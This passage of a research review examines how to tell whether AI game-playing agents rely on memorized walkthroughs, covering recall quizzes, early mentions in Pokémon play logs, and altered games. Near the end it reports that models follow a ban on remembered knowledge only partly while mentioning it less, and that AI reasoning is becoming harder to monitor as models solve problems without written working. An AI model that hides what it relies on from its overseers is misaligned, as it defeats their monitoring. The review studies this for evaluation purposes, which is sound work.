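Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, asked whether agents that play an Atari game well can also play an easier version of it. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder or more varied, which makes a drop in score ambiguous because a human might also do worse. Their test suite, HackAtari, changes values in the emulator's memory while the game is running. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars stand still, so the chicken can just walk across.

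An altered version of Pong shows why making a game easier can cause problems for an agent. The computer opponent stands still while the ball is traveling toward the agent. Normally, the opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the paddle. The change would hardly affect a person, but an agent that learned to watch the paddle loses its cue.

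The agents had trained for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, with sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25. Blüml and colleagues tested them on 17 games and some 30 variations, and every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variations overall. They also recruited about 130 people online for a comparison on 15 games, with one variation each. Each person practiced a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in one, and clearly worse only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of the raw picture handled color changes well, but most gameplay changes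 still lowered their scores.

These numbers probably overstate the difference between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. The people always played the variation last and were still learning, while the agents had stopped, so some of the people's improvement may be practice. IMPALA's average across the variations was still above that of human experts, so losing half of a very high score didn't necessarily mean it played badly. But none of this explains why an agent would do much worse at crossing a road without traffic. It must have learned something narrower than how to play the game, and neither its original score nor sticky actions had revealed this.

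### What carries over to language agents

Sticky actions carry over least well to language agents, because they disrupt a memorized sequence of button presses, and an agent that has read a walkthrough has memorized a plan instead. If an agent has memorized the Oak's Parcel errand and the emulator repeats a quarter of its presses, the agent will sometimes walk one square too far. It will see this in the next screenshot, step back, and enter the shop as planned. One repeated press could make the rest of the Brute's list useless, because its next action depended on the exact history of the game. The language agent acts on the current screen and the next item in its plan, and the noise changes only the screen.

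Go-Explore had already shown this on Atari. Its final networks followed routes found by an earlier search, and they scored well with sticky actions once they had learned to correct small errors. A language agent can already correct such errors if it sees well enough, so sticky actions would mostly test its vision and persistence. They could even mislead, since the score of an agent with poor vision and no memorized plan might drop more than that of an agent with good vision and a complete plan. Random no-ops have even less effect, because the clerk will still have the parcel half a second later. To disrupt a memorized plan, a tester has to change the facts it relies on, such as who has the parcel. A later section covers such altered games.

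Held-out levels also work for language agents, because a walkthrough for one map doesn't help on another, whether the agent memorized it as button presses or as sentences. But Cobbe and colleagues knew exactly which levels their agents had trained on, while someone testing a commercial language model usually doesn't know what was in its training data. The tester also can't reproduce the CoinRun curve by training the model on 100 levels and then on 10,000. A held-out level is safe only if it didn't exist or hadn't been published when the model was trained, and it stops being safe once people post solutions. A new level in a familiar game also has familiar rules, so a good result is evidence that the agent can handle new maps, but not new kinds of games.

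Varied starts carry over as well, though for a different reason than in Atari. A player can use a walkthrough to decide what to do next only if they know what has already happened. A tester could start an agent in Viridian City twice, once before the errand and once after it, with empty notes each time. In the first run the agent should look for the parcel, and in the second it should walk north. An agent that recites the opening of the game will go into the shop both times, while one that checks its inventory or tries the road will not. Random starting points from an ordinary playthrough would be less informative, since guides cover the middle of the game too, but they would still keep one area where the agent gets stuck from deciding the whole result. Claude Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road, and with a saved game from the other side of the cave, it could have attempted the final battles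 in the meantime.

Interval estimates carry over to language agents almost unchanged, because the bootstrap doesn't depend on how the agent plays and needs only several independent runs under the same conditions. With one run per condition, as in most of the public Pokémon results, every resample is that same run and the interval has zero width, which could be mistaken for certainty. The interval also means something slightly different for language agents. In Atari research, each run is usually a newly trained agent, whereas all runs of a language agent use the same trained model, so the interval covers only chance variation during play. More runs can't correct for contamination. A hundred runs by a model that knows the walkthrough would give a very precise estimate of how well it plays with that knowledge. The test design near the end of the report uses intervals to compare conditions that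 differ in what the model could have known.

Machado and colleagues wanted researchers to tune their settings on some games and test on others. Zhang built the Gemini harness during its first run on Pokémon Blue, so a fairer test would use a game that was not used to develop the harness. Machado and colleagues also objected to reporting only the best version of an agent, and that objection applies to playthroughs too. A developer who publishes only the attempt that finished is reporting the best result, which may be far from a typical run.

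## Recall quizzes given without playing

Testers usually can't search a commercial model's training data for walkthroughs, but they can ask the model how to progress in a game it hasn't played. They write questions with known answers, send them without screenshots or play history, and block web search. Without gameplay or help from a harness, the model has to recall the answer from training, guess, or reason from what usually happens in such games. The score therefore depends partly on how guessable the questions are.

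### Two official Pokémon games and two fan-made ones

In September 2026, Ashok and colleagues published a quiz on four Pokémon games. Red and Crystal have had published guides for decades. The other two, Brown and Prism, are ROM hacks with far less documentation. Brown modifies Red and is set in a new region called Rijon, while Prism modifies Crystal and is set mainly in a region called Naljo. All four games have similar menus, vocabulary and story structure, so the researchers could ask the same kinds of questions about each.

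They wrote 100 short-answer questions per game about facts a player needs to progress, such as what triggers an event, which character hands over a key item, or where a route leads. They left out optional content, lists of wild creatures and questions of strategy. For Brown, they worked from their own playthrough and walkthrough notes. For the other three, they used walkthroughs and checked each question against the source. These are some of the questions, slightly shortened:

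| Game | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Which item identifies the ghosts in Pokémon Tower? | Silph Scope |
| Red | Which badge does Brock award? | Boulder Badge |
| Crystal | Which item moves the Sudowoodo blocking the path? | SquirtBottle |
| Crystal | Which move lets the player cross water? | Surf |
| Brown | Which tunnel must the player take from eastern Mt. Boulder? | Rijon Tunnel |
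| Brown | What happens when the player first enters Gravel Town? | Professor Tim meets the player and takes them to his laboratory |
| Prism | What must the player collect to light the fireplace? | Firewood |
| Prism | Which Pokémon does the player obtain in the Acqua Mines? | Larvitar |

The researchers sent each question as a separate request containing only the question and the name of the game, so the model couldn't pick up clues from other questions. They turned off web search where they could, and otherwise checked the records to confirm that the model had used no tools. Human graders marked each answer right, partially right or wrong, ignoring differences in wording, and only right answers counted. Of the 1,600 answers, 32 were partially right, so counting those as wrong made little difference.

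| Model | Red | Crystal | Brown | Prism | Both official games | Both ROM hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 100% | 29% | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 93% | 8% | 16% | 95% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 94% | 13% | 15% | 93% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 61% | 8% | 16% | 60.5% | 12% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 34.5 points higher than Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, on the official games, but the two tied on the ROM hacks. A ranking of models by how well they play Pokémon Red could therefore partly reflect how much they remember about the game.

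Ashok and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers. It was stricter than the human graders, but how much stricter depended on the model being graded. The humans accepted 214 of 400 answers (53.5 percent) from each of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while the automatic grader accepted 49 percent of Claude's and 37 percent of Gemini's. A tester who relied on the automatic grader would have concluded that Claude knew considerably more about these games than Gemini.

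### Fisher's exact test on the scores of GPT-5.6-sol

The researchers used Fisher's exact test to check whether the gap between official games and ROM hacks could be due to chance. These are the counts for GPT-5.6-sol:

| | Right | Not right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official games | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| ROM hacks | 58 | 142 | 200 |
| Total | 258 | 142 | 400 |

Suppose the kind of game made no difference. Then the 142 questions that the model missed could equally well be any 142 of the 400. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n:

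1. There are C(400, 142) possible sets of missed questions, about 4.18 × 10¹¹¹.
2. In C(200, 142) of those sets, about 1.24 × 10⁵¹, every missed question is about a ROM hack.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives a probability of about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶¹.
4. The test is two-sided, so it also counts the equally unlikely opposite result, with every missed question about an official game. That doubles the probability to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶¹, the value that Ashok and colleagues report.

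The largest value for any of the four models was 6.5 × 10⁻²⁵, for Gemma.

These probabilities rule out luck, but they would be just as small if the ROM-hack questions were harder. The examples suggest the questions aren't perfectly matched. Surf lets the player cross water in many Pokémon games, so a model could get that question right without knowing anything about Crystal in particular. The Gravel Town question needs a longer and more specific answer. But a model that had never read about Prism could guess that lighting a fireplace takes firewood, so even 29 percent may overstate what GPT-5.6-sol remembered about the hacks.

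Differences in difficulty are unlikely to account for drops of 48.5 to 83 points, so exposure remains the best explanation. A tester could measure how much guessing contributes by giving the questions to people who know the series well but have never played these four games.

The quiz is also limited as evidence about a particular agent. Ashok and colleagues quizzed four models, but not Gemini 3.6 Flash, which they used for their playthroughs of these games. It probably knows Red about as well as the Gemini model they did quiz, but that is an inference.

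### Route questions from a walkthrough

A program can write a quiz about a text adventure. The player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "go north", so a walkthrough also records which moves connect which places.

Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, quizzed ChatGPT this way on Zork I, a treasure hunt first released in the 1970s. They gave it the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough, then asked where certain moves would lead and how to get from one place to another. ChatGPT got 39.4 percent of the route questions right, but only 3.8 percent of the hardest ones, where the places were two steps apart and the walkthrough had covered the path only in the opposite direction. Because ChatGPT had just read the walkthrough, the questions tested whether it could build a map from a text in front of it, not what it remembered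 from training.

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, turned the method into a recall quiz by not showing the walkthrough to the model. They wanted to check whether their own agent, which ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini, already knew the games in Jericho, a research collection of text adventures. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran up to 300 commands from the walkthrough that Jericho includes for each game.
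2. They recorded the places visited and the moves between them as a graph.
3. They used the graph to write questions about how to get from one place to another in the named game.
4. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact series of commands, with nothing in between.

Kim and Hwang asked 1,650 questions about 11 games. GPT-4.1-mini's scores ranged from 1.4 percent on Pentari to 19.7 percent on Ludicorp. It scored 10.9 percent on Zork I, which is far more famous than either. They write that it scored below 10 percent on eight of the 11 games, but their table has only six such scores. They attribute the higher scores to common commands like "go south" matching by chance, and conclude that their agent's results reflect exploration and reasoning rather than memorized solutions.

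That conclusion is plausible, but the quiz supports it less firmly than Kim and Hwang suggest. They describe the scores as near chance without measuring what chance would be, and that depends on the length of the routes. Tsai and colleagues count ten possible moves, the eight compass directions plus up and down, so a random guess would be right 10 percent of the time for a one-step route and 1 percent for a two-step route. Kim and Hwang could have estimated the chance level by asking for the same routes in a game with an invented name. Their strict matching could also have rejected correct directions written in ordinary prose.

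A walkthrough contains more than routes. A model may know which item gets the player past a monster without knowing the way from the kitchen to the cellar. The Pokémon quiz was mostly about facts like which item to use, so the scores of 10.9 percent on Zork I and 100 percent on Red measure different things, even apart from the difference in models.

In an informal test by Tsai and colleagues, ChatGPT could describe Zork I and vaguely recalled its places and objects. But when they asked for a walkthrough, it made one up, including a brass lantern in the mailbox. A tester who asked only for a walkthrough would have missed what the model could recall.

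### Ten questions about browser games

In *FlashAdventure*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 34 short adventure games once played in web browsers. To check for contamination, they wrote ten questions about five of the games, put them to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and graded the answers by hand. Claude got all ten wrong. GPT-4o got none fully right, but the graders marked three of its answers as partially correct or containing made-up content.

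In one of these, GPT-4o had to describe what to do on Main Street in a Sherlock Holmes game. The right answer was to get a newspaper from the boy selling them. GPT-4o mentioned a boy and a newspaper, but suggested buying the paper from a store. Ahn and colleagues treat this as partial contamination. The answer could equally be a guess, since a newspaper boy is a fairly obvious character for a street in a Sherlock Holmes story.

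Ten questions are also too few to support their finding that Claude showed no signs of contamination. A model that knew a quarter of all such facts would still miss all ten randomly chosen ones about 6 percent of the time. If GPT-4o's three partial answers count as correct, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21 for three against none, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

The choice of each question matters a great deal because there are so few. One was about where a bee is in a crowded picture, which a written guide might well leave out. Another was about the combination of a padlock, 6428, which is a much better test because a guide would probably include it and nobody could guess it.

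### Recognizing a game from a screenshot

In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) quizzed a Gemini model with screenshots instead of written questions. The screenshots came from 12 new games they had built and from three older benchmarks. The model had to name each game and describe its rules.

| Benchmark | Number of games | Games recognized | Mechanics described |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
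| LMGame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign that the model retrieved the older games' rules from memory, and that much less had leaked about the new games. But before building the new games, they searched the web to make sure that the games' names, rules and task descriptions were not already there. The model therefore probably worked out the mechanics of half the new games from the picture or from its knowledge of similar games. It may have done the same for some of the older games, so describing a game's mechanics correctly is poor evidence of memorization.

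Recognizing a game from a screenshot is better evidence of exposure, because a model can't deduce a title that isn't on the screen. But a model could recognize Pokémon Red without knowing how to get into Saffron City.

### Knowing the right answer and not using it

A model may answer a quiz question correctly but fail to act on the same fact in play. Paglieri and colleagues called this the knowing-doing gap. They noticed it in NetHack, a difficult game in which the player descends through a monster-filled dungeon. The dungeon is different in every game, so nobody can memorize a route, but the rules stay the same and a large wiki explains them.

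Paglieri and colleagues asked models in a separate conversation what happens if the player takes the stairs up from the first level. The models correctly answered that the game ends at once, but in play they often left the dungeon this way shortly after starting. They also answered correctly that rotten food can kill the player, yet eating it was a common cause of death. The best model in these tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, made about 1.5 percent of the possible progress. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently.

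The gap has several possible causes. A question about rotten food already mentions the danger, whereas an agent playing the game has to notice that the food might be rotten. The agents could see only the last 16 observations, so they may have lost track of what they were carrying. Failure to recall can't fully explain the gap, because some agents died from overeating even with advice against it in their instructions.

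Ahn and colleagues report a similar case, in which GPT-4o knew a specific fact about a game but didn't act on it when playing. Judging by their grades, the question was whether the player can enter a tent in an escape game and what is inside. Whatever GPT-4o remembered didn't put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the same harness, GPT-4o completed 4.6 percent of milestones and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 6.6 percent.

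A more recent case is harder to classify. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 play Zork I, and none scored much above 75 of the 350 points. In the game's maze, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the maze "has a specific solution". It then considered dropping items to mark its path or trying directions systematically, and went south.

Claude may have known the route and failed to use it, or it may have known only that guides contain a route. Gerrits also points out that the remark is uninformative if Claude didn't know the route, because every maze has a solution. A tester could tell which explanation is right by asking Claude for the route in a separate chat, as Kim and Hwang did with GPT-4.1-mini.

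### Wrong answers and what the screen brings back

A model that scores low on a quiz may still draw on its training when it plays. A written question gives the model only a name and a few words, while a game also provides pictures, dialogue and a choice of objects. Any of these could prompt a memory that the question didn't, just as a person may be unable to describe a route but recognize each turn along it. So a model that scored 12 percent on the ROM hacks might remember somewhat more than that while playing them.

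The *FlashAdventure* quiz offers some evidence on this, because Ahn and colleagues also checked whether each agent acted correctly when it reached the situation in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered all ten questions wrong, but it reached seven of the ten situations and acted correctly in four. It may have worked out what to do from the screen, or the screen may have reminded it of something, and the grades can't distinguish between the two.

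GPT-4o also reached seven situations. It acted correctly in two of the three where its answer had been partially right, and in three of the four where its answer had been wrong. These numbers are too small to do more than illustrate the method, but a tester could repeat the comparison with a few hundred facts. If the agent acted correctly much more often when the model had known the answer beforehand, that would suggest it was using what it remembered. It wouldn't prove this, because the facts a model remembers may also be the easiest to work out during play.

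## Play logs that mention things the game has not yet shown

Unlike a quiz, a play log (the turn-by-turn record of what an agent saw, wrote and pressed) can show what the model recalls without being asked. If the agent writes an item's name before the game has shown it, and the harness didn't supply the name, the model either knew it from training or guessed it.

### Counting early mentions

A tester can turn this into a measurement:

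1. Before reading the log, list facts that the game reveals at a particular moment, such as names, places and plot events.
2. For each fact, find the first screenshot that reveals it. The tester should use the screenshots the model received, because dialogue can pass between one screenshot and the next.
3. Find the first turn in which the model mentions the fact in its reasoning or notes, in any language.
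4. Subtract the turn of the mention from the turn of the screenshot. If the result is positive, the mention was early.
5. Check that the prompt and the harness's other messages didn't contain the fact.
6. Count the facts that the model mentioned early, and also count its predictions that turned out wrong.

The last step counts each fact once, however often the agent mentions it, because agents copy their notes. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes a FireRed run by Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agent delivered Oak's Parcel and noted that it had done so. Sixteen minutes later it rewrote its notes, lost that line and put the errand back on its list. It then spent about 470 turns trying to deliver the parcel again. Each rewrite added another mention of the parcel, but the model had not recalled anything new.

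### Fable 5 on a Chinese FireRed

The idea comes from *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, in which Hu checked Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed from screenshots alone. Hu is a hobbyist and this was a single run, so a second attempt might have gone much faster or slower. But Hu published the code, the full log and all 2,000 frames, so anyone can look up the passages.

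On July 13, 2026, Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of the game for 2,000 turns. The harness would abort the run if a message contained anything besides the screenshot and the model's own notes. The game kept running while the model thought. The model had delivered the parcel by turn 278, reached Pewter City, where the first gym is, by turn 1,381, and won the badge by turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40.

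Hu was about to publish this as a successful replication, but then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, the agent had just chosen the plant creature Bulbasaur in Professor Oak's laboratory. It wrote a plan for the next part of the game in its notes:

| What the agent wrote at turn 78 | When the game showed it | Could a newcomer guess it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will take the fire creature Charmander | Turn 79 | Easily, since only two creatures remained |
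| The rival will challenge the player to a battle | Soon afterwards | Easily, in a game about battles |
| Viridian City is north of here, along Route 1 | On the way there | Perhaps the direction, but not the name |
| A shop there has Oak's Parcel, and the professor gives a Pokédex in return for it | Turn 219 for the parcel | Hardly |

An early mention of a fact is better evidence when the fact is harder to guess. A newcomer choosing at random would name Charmander half of the time, so this prediction alone can at most double the odds that the model knew the plot. The line about the errand is much better evidence than the rest of the plan, because a newcomer might expect some errand but wouldn't come up with the item's name, the shop, the recipient and the reward 141 turns before the clerk hands over the parcel.

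The model also read Chinese text from the game and wrote in English. Its notes and reasoning contain "Viridian" 304 times, "Pewter" 210 times and "Brock", the first gym leader, 153 times, though the screen displayed Viridian City as 常磐市. The English name isn't a translation of the Chinese one, so the model must have known both. This is weaker evidence of a memorized walkthrough, because a bilingual list of place names would have been enough to match them. On Route 3, the model recognized a boy known for talking about his shorts and tried to recall his team. The boy's dialogue may have prompted this, and Hu doesn't report whether the model recalled the team correctly.

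Hu's analysis has some weaknesses. It gives striking examples but no full count of early mentions and no count of failed predictions. Anthropic's interface returned only summaries of the model's thinking, so the wording in the log may not be the model's own, except for the plan at turn 78, which the model wrote in its notes. The turn numbers are also slightly inconsistent. According to the list of milestones, the agent had won its first battle with the rival by turn 72, yet its plan at turn 78 still treated that battle as upcoming. The lead of 141 turns may therefore be slightly off, though not by enough to matter. The prompt for this run also included an instruction to record the current objective, which encouraged the model to write down plans.

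The early mentions continued after Hu removed that line. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes an August 2026 run on a game set in another region, Hoenn. At turn 298, the agent noted that the first gym would use rock creatures. At turn 539, before entering a forest, it wrote that it expected a fight with a member of a criminal gang and a scene with a researcher from a company called Devon. A player new to the game might predict a fight in a forest, but not the researcher's employer. There is still only one run per game, but the second run makes it less likely that the early mentions in the FireRed log were a fluke.

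### A ban on remembered knowledge

Fable 5 wrote its plan at turn 78 despite an instruction in the prompt not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon games. It was supposed to trust only the current screenshot and its own notes, and to go by the screen if it conflicted with its memory.

A developer can't enforce such a rule, because a program can check what goes into the model, as Hu's harness does, but not which memories contributed to a button press. The rule also makes no difference as long as the model remembers correctly. The agent predicted that the rival would take Charmander, saw this happen on the next turn, and carried on. It had relied on the screen, as instructed, but had still played from memory. Hu's wording also left a loophole by listing the notes as a trusted source. Once the agent had written the errand in its notes, it could follow the walkthrough without breaking the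 rule. A stricter ban would, as mentioned earlier, keep the model from reading the screen at all.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions in forecasting. Nine models were given 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told to use only what people knew before January 1, 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had to ignore an outcome they had probably read about. The other events happened later, so the models couldn't know the outcome. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap between them.

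The questions about later events weren't simply harder, because human forecasters did about equally well on both groups. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, had an error of 0.204. (The error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.)

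The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of widely covered events is harder to suppress. If the same is true of games, a similar instruction would work worst for games like FireRed, which have the most guides.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that two prompts based on recall made three models observe a knowledge cutoff better than simpler prompts did. In Gemini's second run on Pokémon Blue, the instruction to play as a newcomer also seems to have had some effect. So banning remembered knowledge may reduce its use, but a tester can't assume that the ban has eliminated it.

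A ban also makes the log harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues had models reason in writing, the instruction to ignore later events made explicit references to them rarer, and over 98 percent of the reasoning contained none. The models still did better on the events they were supposed to ignore. Models trained specifically to reason made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger performance gap. An agent under a ban might stop mentioning the parcel and still walk straight to the shop. A tester who wants to count early mentions should therefore leave the ban out.

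Even without a ban, a log with no early mentions doesn't show that the model played without remembered knowledge, because a model can use a fact without writing it down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One of its tests used math problems that the model had to solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6. Remembering which clerk has a parcel takes much less reasoning. If newer models write less about what they are doing, their logs will contain fewer early mentions even if they remember just as much.

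### Remembering the wrong version

Early mentions also don't show how much the knowledge helped. Fable 5 knew about the parcel in advance, but an agent that didn't would have had to run the same errand before going north. The log could show whether Fable 5 went straight to the shop or tried the road first, but Hu doesn't report this.

The effect of memory is easier to see when a model recalls the wrong game, because the actions it recalls then differ from those the game requires. The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro's long search in Pokémon Blue for the tea, an item that exists only in the remakes. According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, the agent concluded at several points that it needed the tea, and it spent some of the lost hours trying to give it to the thirsty guard.

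This was a natural experiment because the original and the remakes have the same guard and largely the same plot but differ in what he wants. A newcomer might guess that a thirsty guard would like tea, but would be unlikely to search for hours for an item the game had never mentioned. The agent therefore probably remembered the remakes, and this memory affected what it did as well as what it wrote.

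The hours it lost don't measure memorization alone, though. The *Gemini 2.5* report describes context poisoning, in which a false belief gets into an agent's goals and summaries. The agent keeps rereading it there and can take a very long time to abandon it. If its goals had been stored differently, the agent might have given up on the tea much sooner.

Hu's Sapphire run contains a less harmful example. The agent called the game "Chinese Pokemon Ruby" in its notes throughout the run and never checked which version it was playing. Ruby has almost the same plot as Sapphire but a different gang of villains. The agent apparently knew this, because it wrote "Team Aqua/Magma" to cover both gangs. The mistake did no obvious damage, since the route to the first gym is the same in both games.

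Weaker models can confuse one generation of games with another. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer*, which is mainly about a fan-made game, reports that a small Qwen model from Alibaba named Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko as the three creatures on offer at the start of FireRed. All three come from later regions. Like a correct early mention, this mistake shows that the model was drawing on its training, but a tester who counted only correct mentions would miss it.

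A tester can't use mistakes like these to measure how often correct memories help, and can't rely on one occurring. Deliberately changing a fact in the game is more reliable.

### The Crystal control

A comparison with Pokémon Crystal led Hu to a broader conclusion, that how fluently Fable 5 plays a game depends on how precise its memory of the game is, not on how good its vision is. Crystal is set mainly in a region called Johto. Fable 5 played it in Chinese with the same harness and never got past Route 29, the first road. Over 763 turns, including restarts from the beginning, it failed to cross the road all three times, and then Hu's credits ran out. The model's memory of Johto included the next steps in the plot, going to Cherrygrove City and running an errand for a character called Mr. Pokémon, but Hu judged it to be much coarser than its memory of Kanto.

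The evidence for this is weak. In the quiz by Ashok and colleagues, the models did about as well on Crystal as on Red. Fable 5 wasn't among them, but it would be surprising if it knew far less about Crystal than Claude Opus 5 did. The quiz doesn't settle the matter, because it covered plot and items but not the layout of each road. Fable 5 might know the plot of Crystal without knowing where the gaps in the ledges are.

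But it doesn't seem to have remembered the gaps in FireRed either, since it had to find them by probing. On Route 29 it used the same method, worked out that ledges are one-way, and noted each failed attempt, but still didn't get across. A detailed memory of the rival's choices would not have helped it cross.

It also progressed less smoothly in FireRed than the comparison suggests. By turn 679, it had beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest and knew that Pewter City came next, but it took about 700 more turns to get there, some of them spent catching a Pikachu. Kimi K3 also remembered the route but had even more trouble following it. While still on Route 1, it planned its way to Pewter City and decided to save an attack for Brock. But in another run with the same game and harness, which Hu reports in *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, it got only halfway through the forest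 in 2,000 turns.

This looks more like the knowing-doing gap. Ashok and colleagues also gave agents 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, including Red and Crystal. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3 percent. Agents did fairly well with menus but often failed to walk up to an object or person and interact with it. The tested models were smaller than Fable 5, so its rate may be much higher. In *PokeGym*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested agents in a three-dimensional Pokémon game and found that the main obstacle was getting physically stuck, followed by poor planning. The more advanced models often noticed that they were stuck but couldn't free themselves, much like what happened on Route 29.

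Route 29 may also be harder than Route 1. Both games were in Chinese, but Crystal was made for an older console with a smaller screen, so its graphics differ. The agent also kept its notes when the game restarted, so some may have described events that hadn't happened yet in the current attempt.

To test Hu's explanation, someone could ask Fable 5 about the layout of both roads in a separate chat, then have it cross each road several times with empty notes. They could also start it from a saved game in Cherrygrove City. If it then played Crystal about as well as FireRed, the problem was probably that one road, not its memory of Johto.

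## Familiar games with changed names, maps or rules

A tester can check whether an agent is playing from memory by changing something described in the game's guides while keeping the game about as hard. An agent that relied on memory in the original should do worse in the changed version, while the change should make little difference to one that was working things out from the screen.

A tester can change a familiar game's names, its layout or, most deeply, its rules. In the Oak's Parcel errand, for example, the tester could rename the parcel and everyone involved, move the clerk to a shop in another town, or let the player walk north without running the errand. A memorized walkthrough still works with new names once the agent matches them to the old ones. A new layout makes the walkthrough's directions wrong, and new rules may make even its list of tasks wrong.

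### Ace Attorney without its names

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of six well-known video games, includes Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player is a defense lawyer looking for contradictions between testimony and evidence. Fans have posted transcripts online, so a model might know the contradictions in advance. The researchers checked for this in four steps:

1. They asked each model to write out the evidence list and the cross-examinations for the first two cases.
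2. They used Sentence-BERT, a small language model, to turn each of these texts and the real script into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
3. They calculated the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.
4. They added up the similarities for the two cases and compared the totals with the models' scores in the game.

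OpenAI's o3 came closest to the scripts, with similarities of 0.863 and 0.904. The real scripts of the two cases have a similarity of 0.599 to each other, so a model could score about that high just by writing a plausible Ace Attorney case.

Across 11 models, the correlation between similarity and game score was 0.773. This doesn't prove that the models scored well because they remembered the script, since a stronger model is likely to both remember more and reason better. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same total similarity (1.651 and 1.660), but o1 scored 26 and Claude scored 6, so something besides memory had a large effect on their scores.

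The researchers then took three countermeasures. They replaced the names of characters and items with labels like "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A". They rewrote the background and the key contradictions in other words. They also changed the prompt, which now told the model to forget what it knew about the game, to explain the cause, evidence and effect behind each action, and to judge whether it was acting from memory or reasoning. The correlations changed as follows:

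| Correlation of script similarity with | Before, 11 models | Before, 6 models | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 0.773 (p = 0.005) | 0.870 (p = 0.024) | 0.617 (p = 0.192) |
| Leaderboard rank (1 is best) | −0.911 (p < 0.001) | −0.943 (p = 0.005) | −0.700 (p = 0.120) |

The p-values in the last column are consistent with a sample of six models. The correlation of 0.617 is still fairly strong, and it fell short of significance mainly because there were so few models. With 11 models, the same correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.04. With six, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.39 to 0.95, which includes the earlier 0.870, so the whole drop could be chance. *LMGAME-BENCH* nevertheless concludes that the correlation disappeared. In *Lmgame Bench*, a set of conference slides about the same benchmark, Lanxiang Hu, Huo and colleagues make the weaker claim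 that the correlation dropped and that this suggests less memorization.

Even a large and certain drop in the correlation would not show whether the models had relied on memory, because a correlation only compares models with one another. If every model had lost five points when the names were removed, they would all have been relying on memory, but the correlation would be the same. Conversely, the new prompt might have helped the models that had memorized little, which would lower the correlation without disrupting any model's recall.

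Scores from before and after the alteration would be more informative, but *LMGAME-BENCH* doesn't label any scores as coming from the altered version. Its main results include a second set of Ace Attorney scores, which are mostly lower: o3 has 16 points instead of 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 7 instead of 20, although o4-mini has 4 instead of 1. For the same six models, these second scores correlate with script similarity at about 0.65, which is close to the reported 0.617 but doesn't match it, so they may come from different runs.

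The researchers also had o3 rate the models' reasoning in the altered version. Its ratings agreed well with the new ranking (a correlation of −0.85), which they took as confirmation that success now depended on reasoning. However, o3 was one of the ranked models, and a judge may find stronger models' reasoning more convincing whether or not those models also remember the script.

For Super Mario Bros., the researchers looked for memorization without changing the game. They shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to put them back in order. The most accurate, o3, scored 31 percent, against 9 percent for random guessing. Accuracy on this task had no significant correlation with the models' ranking, so the researchers concluded that visual memory was not a major factor. This is weak evidence, because with six models a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81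 to be significant, and one of theirs was −0.71. They got better evidence from a second check, in which five models described the level in words. The descriptions resembled the level less than the real description of the next level does, so the models probably hadn't memorized the layout as text.

### Tic-tac-toe disguised as arithmetic

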